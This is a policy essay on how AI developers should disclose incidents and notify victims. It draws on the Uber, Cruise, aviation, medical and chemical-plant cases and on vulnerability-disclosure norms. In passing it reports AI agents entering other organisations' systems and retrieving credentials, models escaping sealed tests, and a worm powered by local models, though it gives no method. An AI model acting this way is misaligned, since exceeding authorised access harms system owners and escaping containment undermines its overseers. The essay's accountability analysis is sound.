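### Why a company may prefer not to look

The formula applies only if the company knows about the incident. A company that hasn't looked for incidents can't be hiding one, so it avoids F. If outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the incident, not looking costs the company an average of 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million. Looking and then telling costs $20 million plus the search.

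A higher penalty for concealment doesn't change this comparison, because it applies only to companies that know about an incident. It may even discourage companies from looking, since a company that looks takes on a duty it didn't have before. Deadlines that run from discovery have the same weakness. To make looking worthwhile, a law would need a separate penalty for poor monitoring. In this example, that penalty would also have to be about $47 million, plus the cost of the search.

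A company has its own reasons to look for faults, because it can fix those it finds early before they cause something worse. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests may gain more by finding a hole in its test environment than it loses by admitting to three break-ins.

Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers quickly found similar incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. The developers could evidently have checked earlier, but fear of a reporting duty is unlikely to explain the delay, because they had hardly any duty to report such events. It seems more likely that nobody had thought to check, even though the companies were free to keep quiet about anything they found.

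Matias and Zhang also warn about incidents that no developer is in a position to look into. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one device to the next) that could adapt its strategy as it spread. The maker of such a model has no logs of what it does on other people's computers. Penalties and safe harbours for developers would not reveal those incidents, so reports would have to come from the people who noticed the damage.

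### Uber's 2016 breach

The ride-hailing company Uber hid a data breach that it had a legal duty to tell people about. The appeal court's opinion in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025) describes the breach and the cover-up. In October 2016, hackers found login keys in Uber's private code and used them to download unencrypted data, including the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The breach exposed information about 57 million users in all, according to *Former Uber CSO found guilty of obstruction in attempted data breach cover-up* (Shein, 2022).

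The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a similar 2014 breach at Uber. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, had testified to the commission about how the company encrypted its data. His team realised that news of a second breach would "play very badly based on previous assertions". Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who report security flaws.

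Uber kept the breach secret for about a year. In 2017 it hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded no data. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. The FTC withdrew a settlement it had provisionally accepted and prepared a new one with more reporting obligations. In 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

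Paying the hackers was a bad decision in hindsight, but it might have looked sensible to someone who thought the incident would stay secret. A change of management is one of the less predictable things that can raise the chance of discovery, because a new chief executive has little reason to protect a predecessor's decisions.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime that someone else committed (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*). He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, 2025). The appeal court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to review it, MLex reported in June 2026 (*Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*).

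Hiding an incident can make an AI company's executives criminals only in some circumstances. The obstruction charge required a pending federal proceeding, and Sullivan was hiding a breach from an agency that had questioned him on the subject. The misprision charge required somebody to have committed a felony, as the hackers had. If a developer's model breaks into a company without any person intending it, there may be no felony for an executive to conceal. An executive who kept quiet about such a break-in before any investigation began might be safe from both charges.

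Uber's duty to disclose also helped the prosecution. Sullivan argued that the jury might have convicted him for withholding information he personally had no duty to give. McKeown answered that the jury must also have found that he caused Uber to violate its own duty to disclose, and nobody disputed that Uber had one. If the law doesn't require an AI company to disclose an incident, prosecutors can't make that argument.

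### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told the press about the collision and the braking but not the dragging, which it also left out of its report to the federal road safety regulator.

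Cruise played a video of the crash at meetings with officials, but poor internet connections interrupted it, and staff didn't explain what the officials might have missed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had mostly intended the video to show officials what happened without further explanation. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Over 100 employees knew about the dragging before meetings with officials on 3 October. If 100 employees each had even a 1% chance of speaking up, independently of the others, there would have been a 63% chance that at least one did. But many may have assumed that somebody else had told the regulators.

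California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing misrepresentation among its reasons. Cruise later paid about $2.1 million in total: $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise. The crash itself might have led to some of that cost even if Cruise had been frank from the start, but the permits were clearly worth far more to the company than the fines.

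SB 53 doesn't require a permit to run a model, so it gives California no comparable leverage over AI developers. Cruise's case also suggests that a duty to tell should specify what a notice must include. Otherwise, a company could technically meet the duty by telling the victim about a break-in but not what its agent copied.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies already have to be truthful about bad news in their securities filings, so researchers have searched those filings for AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. They could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the annual reports, quarterly reports and required notices of major events that each company filed over the following 12 months.

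Only 4 of the 307 incidents were identifiable in the filings. In three more cases, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they had nothing relevant. The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company might warn about chatbots after its chatbot had invaded someone's privacy, but say nothing about privacy.

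The search seems to have been thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents, without using search terms, and found no disclosures they had missed. The cases involving legal consequences are less certain, because a second reader classified all three differently.

The companies may have had no duty to mention most of these incidents, because securities rules cover only what is material to investors, so the omissions are not necessarily evidence of mass concealment. When an event's consequences are uncertain, materiality depends on how likely and how large they are. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents, and a chatbot's false answer rarely affects the value of companies that large, even when it seriously harms the person it defames.

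The incidents that did reach the filings fit this explanation. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in costs from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported the $478 million for Cruise. Most of the others involved lawsuits or investigations. If materiality is the reason, smaller companies should also be more likely to mention a given incident. The five companies with the most incidents substantively mentioned 3 of 254, while the rest mentioned 4 of 53. But three of those four were at General Motors, a large company, so this is weak support.

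The severity of the harm might also have affected whether companies mentioned an incident, but seven mentions are too few to tell. Even if companies had mentioned severe incidents three times as often as minor ones, the study would have had less than a one in four chance of detecting the difference.

All 307 incidents had also appeared in the press. A company that leaves a well-known failure out of its annual report isn't keeping it secret, and an incident that a company successfully hid could not have entered the study at all. The figures therefore don't measure how often companies conceal incidents. They do make it hard to argue that investor rules already provide enough disclosure, particularly since OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned and fell outside the study. (Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing by late October, according to a photo caption in Hoefer's article.)

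British companies also rarely disclose harm from AI. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained anything substantive about it. Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed an actual harm.

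Companies may find general warnings useful because they take little effort and offer some protection. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that type of risk. They also cite evidence from cybersecurity, where companies' statements about cyber risk had been associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to include such statements whatever their exposure. A duty to describe risks can evidently lead companies to publish uninformative statements.

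Requiring companies to report particular events might work better. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose a dedicated item for AI incidents in the notices that companies file after major events. But they would keep the materiality test, which would exclude most harm to outsiders. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities hold companies to account for such harm until it becomes expensive enough to matter to investors. That would bring more incidents within the duty, but it would also raise D and so increase the temptation to hide incidents that nobody else has noticed.

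### What aviation keeps confidential

Supporters of confidential reporting often point to aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

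The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports the next year. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report anything they think was unsafe to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details, sends alerts about urgent hazards and publishes the reports in a searchable database. The system has received about two million reports.

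Someone who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it independently. The FAA can still record that the violation happened. The protection covers only inadvertent violations, and people lose it if the FAA has found them in violation within the past five years. It doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

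The system therefore protects individual employees who report near-misses and minor mistakes, but it doesn't let an airline keep a crash confidential. Airlines must notify federal investigators of an accident immediately, the investigators publish their findings, and a 1996 law requires airlines to have plans for notifying passengers' families. Aviation's record supports confidentiality for an engineer who reports that a test machine can reach the internet. It gives little support to a developer that wants to keep a completed break-in secret from the company whose systems its agent entered.

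Voluntary reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report. Other aviation systems come closer to a full count. Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. It helped that at least ten other sources supplemented the main one, and probably also that few people blame pilots for these collisions.

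### Telling patients about medical errors

Hospitals once feared, much as AI developers do, that disclosing mistakes would bring lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to investigate errors, tell patients what it found, and apologise and offer compensation if its care had been at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined claims against the health system from 1995 to 2007.

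New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.8. The typical claim also took less time to resolve, and the health system's liability costs fell. In terms of the model, Michigan's managers might once have overestimated D. If other organisations make the same mistake, they will hide incidents that would be cheaper to admit.

The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the programme. The programme also offered money as well as disclosing errors, and patients might have reacted differently to disclosure alone. The health system insured itself and employed its doctors, so it could make offers without persuading an outside insurer. Still, the results are evidence against the prediction that disclosure would greatly increase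 claims.

Research on apology laws is less encouraging. Many US states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, in the hope that doctors will speak more freely and patients will sue less. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk. Among doctors who don't perform surgery, they seem to have increased the number of lawsuits. One explanation is that an apology can alert a patient to a mistake she would never have noticed. AI developers could face the same problem when victims have noticed nothing, like some of those in the Claude break-ins. The results may differ from Michigan's because apology laws protect the doctor's words without giving the patient an investigation or an offer.

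Since 2014, National Health Service hospital trusts in England have had to tell patients or their families about incidents that cause significant harm, apologise, and follow up in writing with what they learn. Other care providers have had the same duty since 2015. Hiding such an incident is a criminal offence, but the maximum fine is only £2,500. With a 30% chance of discovery, that fine would deter concealment only if telling cost less than about £1,100.

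The first prosecution came in 2020, against a trust in Plymouth that had not been open with the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy. The court fined the trust £1,600 and ordered it to pay more than £10,000 in costs. The small number of prosecutions could mean that hospitals usually comply, or that the regulator rarely checks. People who answered a government call for evidence in 2024 complained that compliance was inconsistent. If the duty does work, it must be mostly because of professional rules, inspections and the consciences of staff, since the fine is too small to be the main reason.

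### Confidential reports alongside notice to victims

Medicine already combines confidential reporting with notice to victims. A 2005 US law lets hospitals send safety analyses to specialist organisations and generally keeps those analyses out of court. It doesn't protect the patient's medical record or other original records, so a hospital can't hide the facts of an incident by putting them in a confidential report. In England, the national body that investigates health safety keeps most of what staff tell it confidential, but the hospital still owes the patient an explanation.

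An equivalent rule for AI incidents would protect a developer's analysis of why its controls failed, but not the logs or the facts that a victim needs. Engineers could tell investigators which person ignored a warning without giving that statement to the victim's lawyers, though the lawyers could still demand the logs and question the engineers directly.

Proposals for confidential AI reporting often leave out notice to victims. The framework that IAPS summarises, for example, does not include people harmed by an incident among the recipients, although it would not prevent a company from telling them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people often treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as interchangeable, though each has its own purpose. Notifying victims serves a fourth purpose, and a rule designed for any of the other three is likely to leave out that notice.

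Direct notice will still tempt some companies to hide incidents more than a purely confidential system would. A legislature could offset this by protecting a company's analysis only after the company has told the victims it can identify. A developer that hid a break-in would then lose the protection and pay the fine, which would raise F without changing the statutory maximum. Near-misses with no victim could keep the protection automatically, as they mostly do in aviation.

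## Whether incident details help attackers

Describing an incident can sometimes help someone cause another, and a company may also give this as a reason to stay silent. But most of what victims need to know is useless to an attacker, and the dangerous details usually become much less dangerous once the flaw is fixed.

### What Bostrom meant by an information hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information, once it spreads, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three types matter most here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person can work out the rest, and sometimes only needs to learn that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Attackers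 have many options to search through, so a defender who announces its worst weakness saves them a lot of work.

A step-by-step account of an AI agent's break-in would be a data hazard. The first news that an agent could escape a sealed test may have been an idea hazard. But by the autumn of 2026 several developers had announced such escapes, so an attacker would have learned very little from another announcement.

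Bostrom's list also includes the "embarrassment hazard", which covers damage to reputation. A company that calls its own embarrassment an information hazard is therefore using the term correctly, but listeners will think it means information that could help attackers. Bostrom catalogued these harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness. He thought the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist, and he warned that clumsy attempts at suppression attract attention.

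The reporting framework that Noam Kolt and colleagues propose is more practical, because it separates information hazards from legal liability, reputational damage and the loss of trade secrets. Removing a developer's name from a report protects the developer's reputation, and a safe harbour limits its liability. Neither requires withholding technical details. Limiting who receives those details can protect trade secrets and also keep the details from attackers, so a company that asks for such limits should say whether it is worried about trade secrets or attackers.

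### The four parts of a notice

An incident notice can tell people that something happened, whom it affected, what they should do, and how the AI system did it.

Disclosing only that an incident happened is rarely dangerous. A criminal can't use the news that an agent entered three unnamed companies in May, for example. The main exception is a public announcement that identifies a system before its owner has repaired it. Australia therefore had a fair reason to hold back its announcement about the Medicare portal until the flaw was fixed, but not to delay telling the agency that had to fix it.

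A victim's name has some value to attackers, who may guess that a company with one weakness has others. The more common concern is that the victim doesn't want its customers to know about the incident. Both are reasons for the developer to leave the name out of a public statement, but neither applies to a private message to the victim.

Even advice on how to fix a flaw can help attackers. A skilled reader can infer roughly where the flaw was from an instruction to update one component, and attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. But people can't make a repair they haven't been told about, so withholding the advice would usually do more harm.

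The dangerous detail is the method of attack, because a working description lets less skilled people repeat it on every system with the same weakness. The exact wording that got past one model's safeguards, for example, may also work on a competitor's model. A full account of an incident also contains many details that no attacker could use but a victim's lawyer would want, such as the date an engineer first noticed something odd or the name of the manager who dismissed it.

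Many AI incidents involve no dangerous method. The model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police used a public web form. Hackers would also find nothing to copy in hiring software that wrongly rejects applicants or a hospital system that recommends the wrong dose. A company that cites information hazards to justify its silence about such incidents probably has another reason for it.

### Worst-case scenarios in reading rooms

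US regulators had a similar argument about chemical plants in the 1990s. The Clean Air Act requires plants with large stocks of certain dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan includes a worst-case scenario, which estimates how far an accidental release could spread and how many people live within its reach. The plans were public, and the EPA meant to post them online in searchable form.

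The FBI objected after hearing at a meeting in December 1997 about the plan to put chemical plants' worst-case scenarios online. *Potential Effects of Electronic Dissemination of Chemical 'Worst Case Senarios' Data* (Burnham, 1999), testimony to Congress by the chief of the FBI's domestic terrorism section, describes four Ku Klux Klan members who plotted to attack a refinery near Dallas as a diversion from a robbery. The case proved that some people would attack such a site, but it was weak evidence against the website because the plotters had chosen their target without it. The better objection was that the search function of a national database would let someone sort every plant in the country by the number of people it might kill. Residents who want to know about a nearby plant don't need that, although campaigners wanted national comparisons so that they could put pressure on the worst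 plants.

In November 1998, the EPA dropped its plan to post the plants' chemical casualty scenarios online. It conceded in a letter, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Won’t Post Chemical Casualty Data on Internet*, that plants might be terrorist targets even without the data online. Congress then passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which barred officials from releasing the scenarios except as new regulations allowed, with fines of up to $1 million a year for deliberate violations. Approved researchers could see the data but not pass it on. Plants could still publish their own scenarios, and most had to hold a public meeting within 180 days to explain what their plans meant for the neighbourhood.

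The regulations in EPA and DOJ's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) set up at least 50 federal reading rooms where anyone with photo identification could read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month. Visitors could take handwritten notes but no copies. People could also see the scenarios for plants that threatened the area where they lived or worked, and these did not count towards the ten.

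The regulations also created a lookup service, which was probably the best part of the scheme. A person could submit the address of a home or school and learn whether it might lie in a plant's danger zone, without seeing the scenario. AI developers could offer a similar service that lets the owner of a server enter its internet address and find out whether an agent had reached it, without publishing a list of targets. The service would need to check that the person asking controlled the server, or attackers could use it to look for weak ones.

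The two agencies had concluded that public access would encourage plants to prevent accidents, and that a searchable online database would raise the risk of deliberate attacks. They also pointed out that one successful attack could do more harm than many accidents. But accidents are common. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, counts more than 2,800 reported incidents at plants in the programme since 2004, with 113 deaths. That is between two and three incidents a week, and neighbours could have used the information in each one.

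### The Arkema fire

In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey flooded Arkema's chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. The plant lost the refrigeration that kept its organic peroxides stable, and they began to burn early on 31 August. Officials had kept a public highway open inside the 1.5-mile evacuation zone because of the hurricane relief effort. Vapour drifted across the highway, and 21 emergency responders sought medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Extreme Weather, Extreme Consequences*.

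Residents wanted to know what was in the smoke, but Texas Tribune (2017) reported that Arkema released only a list of the chemicals at the site, without their quantities or locations. Its chief executive spoke of balancing the public's right to know with the public's "right to be secure". Texas had made this refusal easier in 2014, when its attorney general, Greg Abbott, cited terrorism in ruling that the state could withhold chemical inventories filed under the 1986 right-to-know Act. Abbott said residents could ask the plants directly, but companies had ten days to answer, which is too long during a fire. It was also unclear whether any agency punished companies that didn't answer.

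Arkema also told a television station that the state's environmental agency had asked it not to hand over the inventory, which the agency denied (ABC13, *Chemical plant crisis continues as company struggles to explain what happened*, 2017). Whoever was right, the security argument was very weak by then, because the fire at the plant was already on television.

Responders were told little more than residents. In the Texas Tribune's *As lawsuits over Texas chemical disaster add up, advocates blame Arkema* (2018), a sheriff's deputy said his unit knew only the words "organic peroxide", and that medical staff were looking it up on Google at the roadside. A county lawyer said the briefing beforehand had left out the chemicals' names. Neither man was neutral, as the county and many responders were suing Arkema. But officials from the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, also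 said the company had not adequately warned responders (Texas Tribune (2018)).

Making the files public would have solved only part of this problem. The peroxides that burned weren't on the federal list for worst-case planning, so Arkema's plan did not cover them. Someone who visited a reading room in July would have found information about sulphur dioxide and isobutylene instead. People can blame secrecy for their ignorance when the law never required anyone to record the information. Incident reports under California's SB 53 have the same weakness, because they don't have to identify the victim.

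The federal rules have since changed direction several times. A regulation from the last weeks of the Obama administration would have given the public easier access to the plans and required more coordination with responders, but five months before the fire, the Trump administration delayed it. Mathy Stanislaus, a former EPA official who had worked on the regulation, said it probably wouldn't have prevented the fire but could have greatly reduced the danger to responders. In 2024 the EPA adopted a new rule requiring plants to give hazard information to people nearby who asked for it.

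In February, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed withdrawing most of those duties. EPA's *Fact Sheet* says the agency would instead provide limited information through its own online tool, to meet both emergency needs and security concerns. Earthjustice still described this as a proposal in late September. A good public tool might well serve residents better than a right to ask each company, since asking worked poorly in Texas, but a single agency could then decide how much everyone sees. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) opposed several of the changes and counted 335 accidents with effects beyond the plant between 2014 and 2023, or about one every 11 days.

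### How software researchers disclose flaws

Software security has a more refined approach, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, usually the software's maker, and sets a deadline. The finder publishes the details when the fix is ready or the deadline passes. The CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that has handled such reports since the 1980s, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a research team at Google, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker meets the 90-day deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so users can install the fix.

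In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the date the disclosure deadline expires within a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, but withholds the technical details.

The deadline exists because a maker without one will tend to take too long to repair a flaw, since it pays for the repair while its customers bear most of the harm from an attack. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues tested whether publication changes this, using records from CERT and a public database of flaws. They reported in 2010 that a maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment once the flaw was public. If repairs otherwise took 50 days on average, and the chance of a repair stayed constant over time, publication on the first day would cut the average to 20. The flaws were not published at random, so some of the difference could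 have other causes. The study also measured the effect of actual publication, while a deadline is only a threat to publish, but that threat should also speed up repairs if the maker believes it.

Publication also helps attackers. In a 2012 study, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș examined records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Both sides of the argument can use this result, because the first victims were undefended while the flaws were secret, and people who were slow to update were exposed once the flaws were published.

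In an earlier study, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that attacks jumped when a software maker released a fix for a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. Fixing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. The jump probably happened because the fix revealed the flaw to attackers before many users had installed it. This is a good argument for Project Zero's extra 30 days, and for warning the most exposed users first.

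### What AI does to the deadlines

By 2026 AI tools were finding software flaws faster than people could repair them, which strains a disclosure system built around the pace of human researchers. A volunteer who maintains free software might be able to repair ten flaws a month. If an AI tool reported 100 at once with a 90-day deadline, the volunteer would have repaired 30 when it expired, and the finder would publish the other 70 before they were repaired. A ten-month deadline would leave time to repair them all.

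But a longer deadline is safe only if nobody else finds the same flaws in the meantime. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, they would find four of the 70. But that estimate dates from when finding flaws took rare expertise. Two people who run similar AI tools on the same program are much more likely to find the same flaw, and if the rate were 50%, outsiders would find 35. AI therefore strengthens the case for both longer and shorter deadlines. It is probably better to send a tested repair with each report and start with the most dangerous flaws than to extend the deadline, which also gives outsiders more time to find them.

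### How much detail to put in an AI notice

In software, the maker can usually repair a flaw, and the maker's customers are at risk from it. When an AI agent breaks into a company, the victim often has to make the repair, or at least disconnect the system. Coordinated disclosure would then begin with a private message to the victim. In these cases, the risk that details will help attackers is a reason to notify the victim promptly and directly, though companies may cite it as a reason for silence.

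The victim needs to know when the intrusion happened, what data the agent reached, which weakness it used and where it left traces. It doesn't need the instructions that made the model behave that way, and a small firm may not be able to keep them safe. Kolt and colleagues divide the information similarly, though mainly to protect trade secrets. Incident reports sent to other developers would describe the dangerous use but leave out how the developer built and trained the model. Developers could also share evidence of dangerous capabilities with only some government agencies.

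| Part of the notice | Who needs it at once | When the public can have it |
|---|---|---|
| That an incident happened | Affected parties | At once, unless it points to an unrepaired system |
| Whom it affected | Each affected party, about itself | When that party agrees |
| What to do | Anyone who has to act | As soon as there is something the public can do |
| How the AI system did it | Whoever can repair the flaw | After the repair and some time to install it |

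The last row doesn't work when no repair is possible. A developer can change a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. If someone finds a way past the safeguards, those copies will stay vulnerable however long everyone waits. It may be right to withhold such a method indefinitely, but people whom the model harmed can still learn what it did to them.

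### When the hazard is an excuse

Bostrom observed that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. The 1999 chemical law fits this pattern fairly well. Besides restricting the scenarios, it exempted propane retailers and many other users of flammable fuel from the planning programme, which was unrelated to the concern that terrorists would find information online.

What a company withholds, and from whom, is a fair test of its motive. A company that fears attackers should withhold the method, tell those who can fix the problem, and be able to name the event after which it will publish. Fear of attackers can't explain withholding dates or not telling the victim. The company may have another good reason. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve in which publishing transcripts of its policy meetings seemed to stifle dissent, and engineers may likewise speak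 more openly to investigators in private. But a company with that reason should state it so that others can judge it.

The developer can't be the only judge, since it may be protecting itself. Officials have biases too. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people who work with secrets gain status from their access and so tend to see publication as a danger. In 1999 the FBI suggested that the affected community should be the "final arbiter" of how the worst-case data spread further. Victims could reasonably have that power over their own names and the account of what happened to them, but they shouldn't have it over a flaw in software that thousands of others also use.

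A sensible default would let the developer withhold the method without permission for a fixed period, perhaps the 90 days already familiar to software makers. To withhold it longer, the developer would have to persuade someone independent. The independent investigation board that Dixon and Frase propose could make this decision, because it would need the technical details anyway to find the cause of an incident. The board could also be wrong, so its decisions should expire. The 1999 law required the president to reconsider the chemical regulations within six years. That would be far too long for AI, because a dangerous method may become useless or widely known within months.

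## Whom to notify, when, and who should send the notice

Direct notice works only if a company can find the affected party and get a message to someone who will act on it. This is fairly easy for many AI incidents, but difficult when the developer doesn't know who the affected people are or when someone other than the company should deliver the news.

### Finding the affected party

Users are the easiest to reach because they have accounts. But many people use a developer's model through another company's product, and only that company, the deployer, knows who they are. An account may also belong to someone other than the person harmed. A notice that a model gave a teenager dangerous advice could go to the parent who pays for the subscription, which may help or make things worse, depending on the family.

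If an agent enters an organisation's system, the developer's logs should show which address it connected to. A web address usually identifies the owner, but a numerical IP address may lead only to a cloud company that rents out the machine. That company may refuse to name its customer, but it can forward a message.

A single set of tests can affect several owners. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI reported that its August 2026 review had found activity on the websites of four Australian bodies. Two were federal, one belonged to New South Wales and one to Victoria, so a message to Services Australia reached only one of the four owners.

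In Victoria, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and settings from a health reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depended on the Victorian agency's policies. A developer in that position has to tell the system's owner about the incident, because it can't finish its investigation without asking the owner what was meant to be accessible.

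People wrongly assessed by an automated system are harder to find. The developer of hiring software may know that one version had a fault, but only the employers know whom it rejected. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors and poison control centres each see part of the harm. The developer should therefore tell every deployer that used the faulty version, and each deployer should tell the people it assessed. White explains in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that from 10 December 2026, Australian organisations will have to be open about using programs that make or substantially shape significant decisions about people. That should at least make it easier to identify which organisations to ask.

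A town has no account or server through which to notify it, but its council or police can usually reach the residents. They also know which families need a visit before everyone else hears.

| Affected party | Who can identify them | Best sender | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Company that runs the account | The same company | Notice in the product or on its website |
| Organisation whose system an agent entered | Developer, from its logs | Developer, by telephone and in writing | Hosting company or national cybersecurity agency |
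| Person misjudged by an automated decision | Deployer | Deployer, with facts from the developer | Regulator that oversees the deployer |
| Bereaved family | Police | Police liaison officer, with a statement from the company | The family's lawyer |
| Town or other community | Local authority | Local authority | Public statement through local media |

### Who should send the notice

Whoever can identify the recipient should usually send the notice, because each extra intermediary adds delay and may fail to pass it on. The main exceptions are when someone has died, because an email from a company would be cruel, and when the recipient has no reason to believe the sender.

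An AI company's notice can easily be mistaken for a scam, because it comes from a stranger who says his company's software has broken into the recipient's server. One of the three organisations that Claude models entered had not answered Anthropic when the company published its findings, and it may have taken the message for a scam. A sender can help by including something the owner can check. OpenAI's email to Services Australia mentioned a small test file that its model had created on the server, according to Information Age. The sender should also give a telephone number that appears on the company's own website, and a national cybersecurity agency can vouch for the message.

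At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained why the company had used an inbox for security tips. White quotes him as saying that staff saw "a technical situation" and "wanted to contact the technical counterparts". Kwon said that, in retrospect, going to government officials would have been more appropriate.

The staff's instinct was reasonable, since a minister's office can't repair a web portal, but they should have checked that an engineer had received the message. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but it checked the tip inbox only once a day. A phone call to the centre would probably have reached an analyst at 2.42 in the morning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the email ran to five paragraphs and ended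 "Best". OpenAI had reportedly used AI to help write it. None of this would have mattered much if somebody had followed the email with a call.

Officials needed a separate message because they had to decide what to tell the public. OpenAI had an unusually good opportunity to deliver one when Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in September, but Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach.

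A regulator is a poor choice to send the first notice when the developer already knows the owner, because officials will want to verify the report before passing it on. Regulators are more useful when a deployer refuses to tell people about its own mistake. A developer could send the regulator a list of the deployers it has warned, so that an employer who received a warning couldn't quietly ignore it.

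### An early notice or a complete one

OpenAI said it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. Waiting didn't ensure that they got the right facts the first time, which is the usual argument for it. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys that open other systems. In a statement published 18 days later, it said the model had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have learned this in between, or it may have used the word differently in the two documents. Either way, a security team that is told there is no evidence of access to credentials has less reason to change its passwords right away.

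A short early notice would have been safer if it had listed what OpenAI had not yet checked. Such a notice needs only the time of the intrusion, the system involved, what the agent is known to have reached, a person to call and the date of the next update. The sender can correct it later. American chemical plants already work this way. They report what they know by telephone, then send a written report within 30 days.

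The main drawback of early notice is false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false alarm costs the system's owner $10,000 to investigate, and that each day a real weakness goes unrepaired costs the owner $2,000 on average. If the developer would need 29 days to find out whether an intrusion was real, notifying the owner immediately is cheaper on average when the chance that it was real exceeds about 15%. If the developer would need only three days, the chance must exceed about 63%. A developer with a doubtful lead may therefore reasonably take a few days to check it, but not a month.

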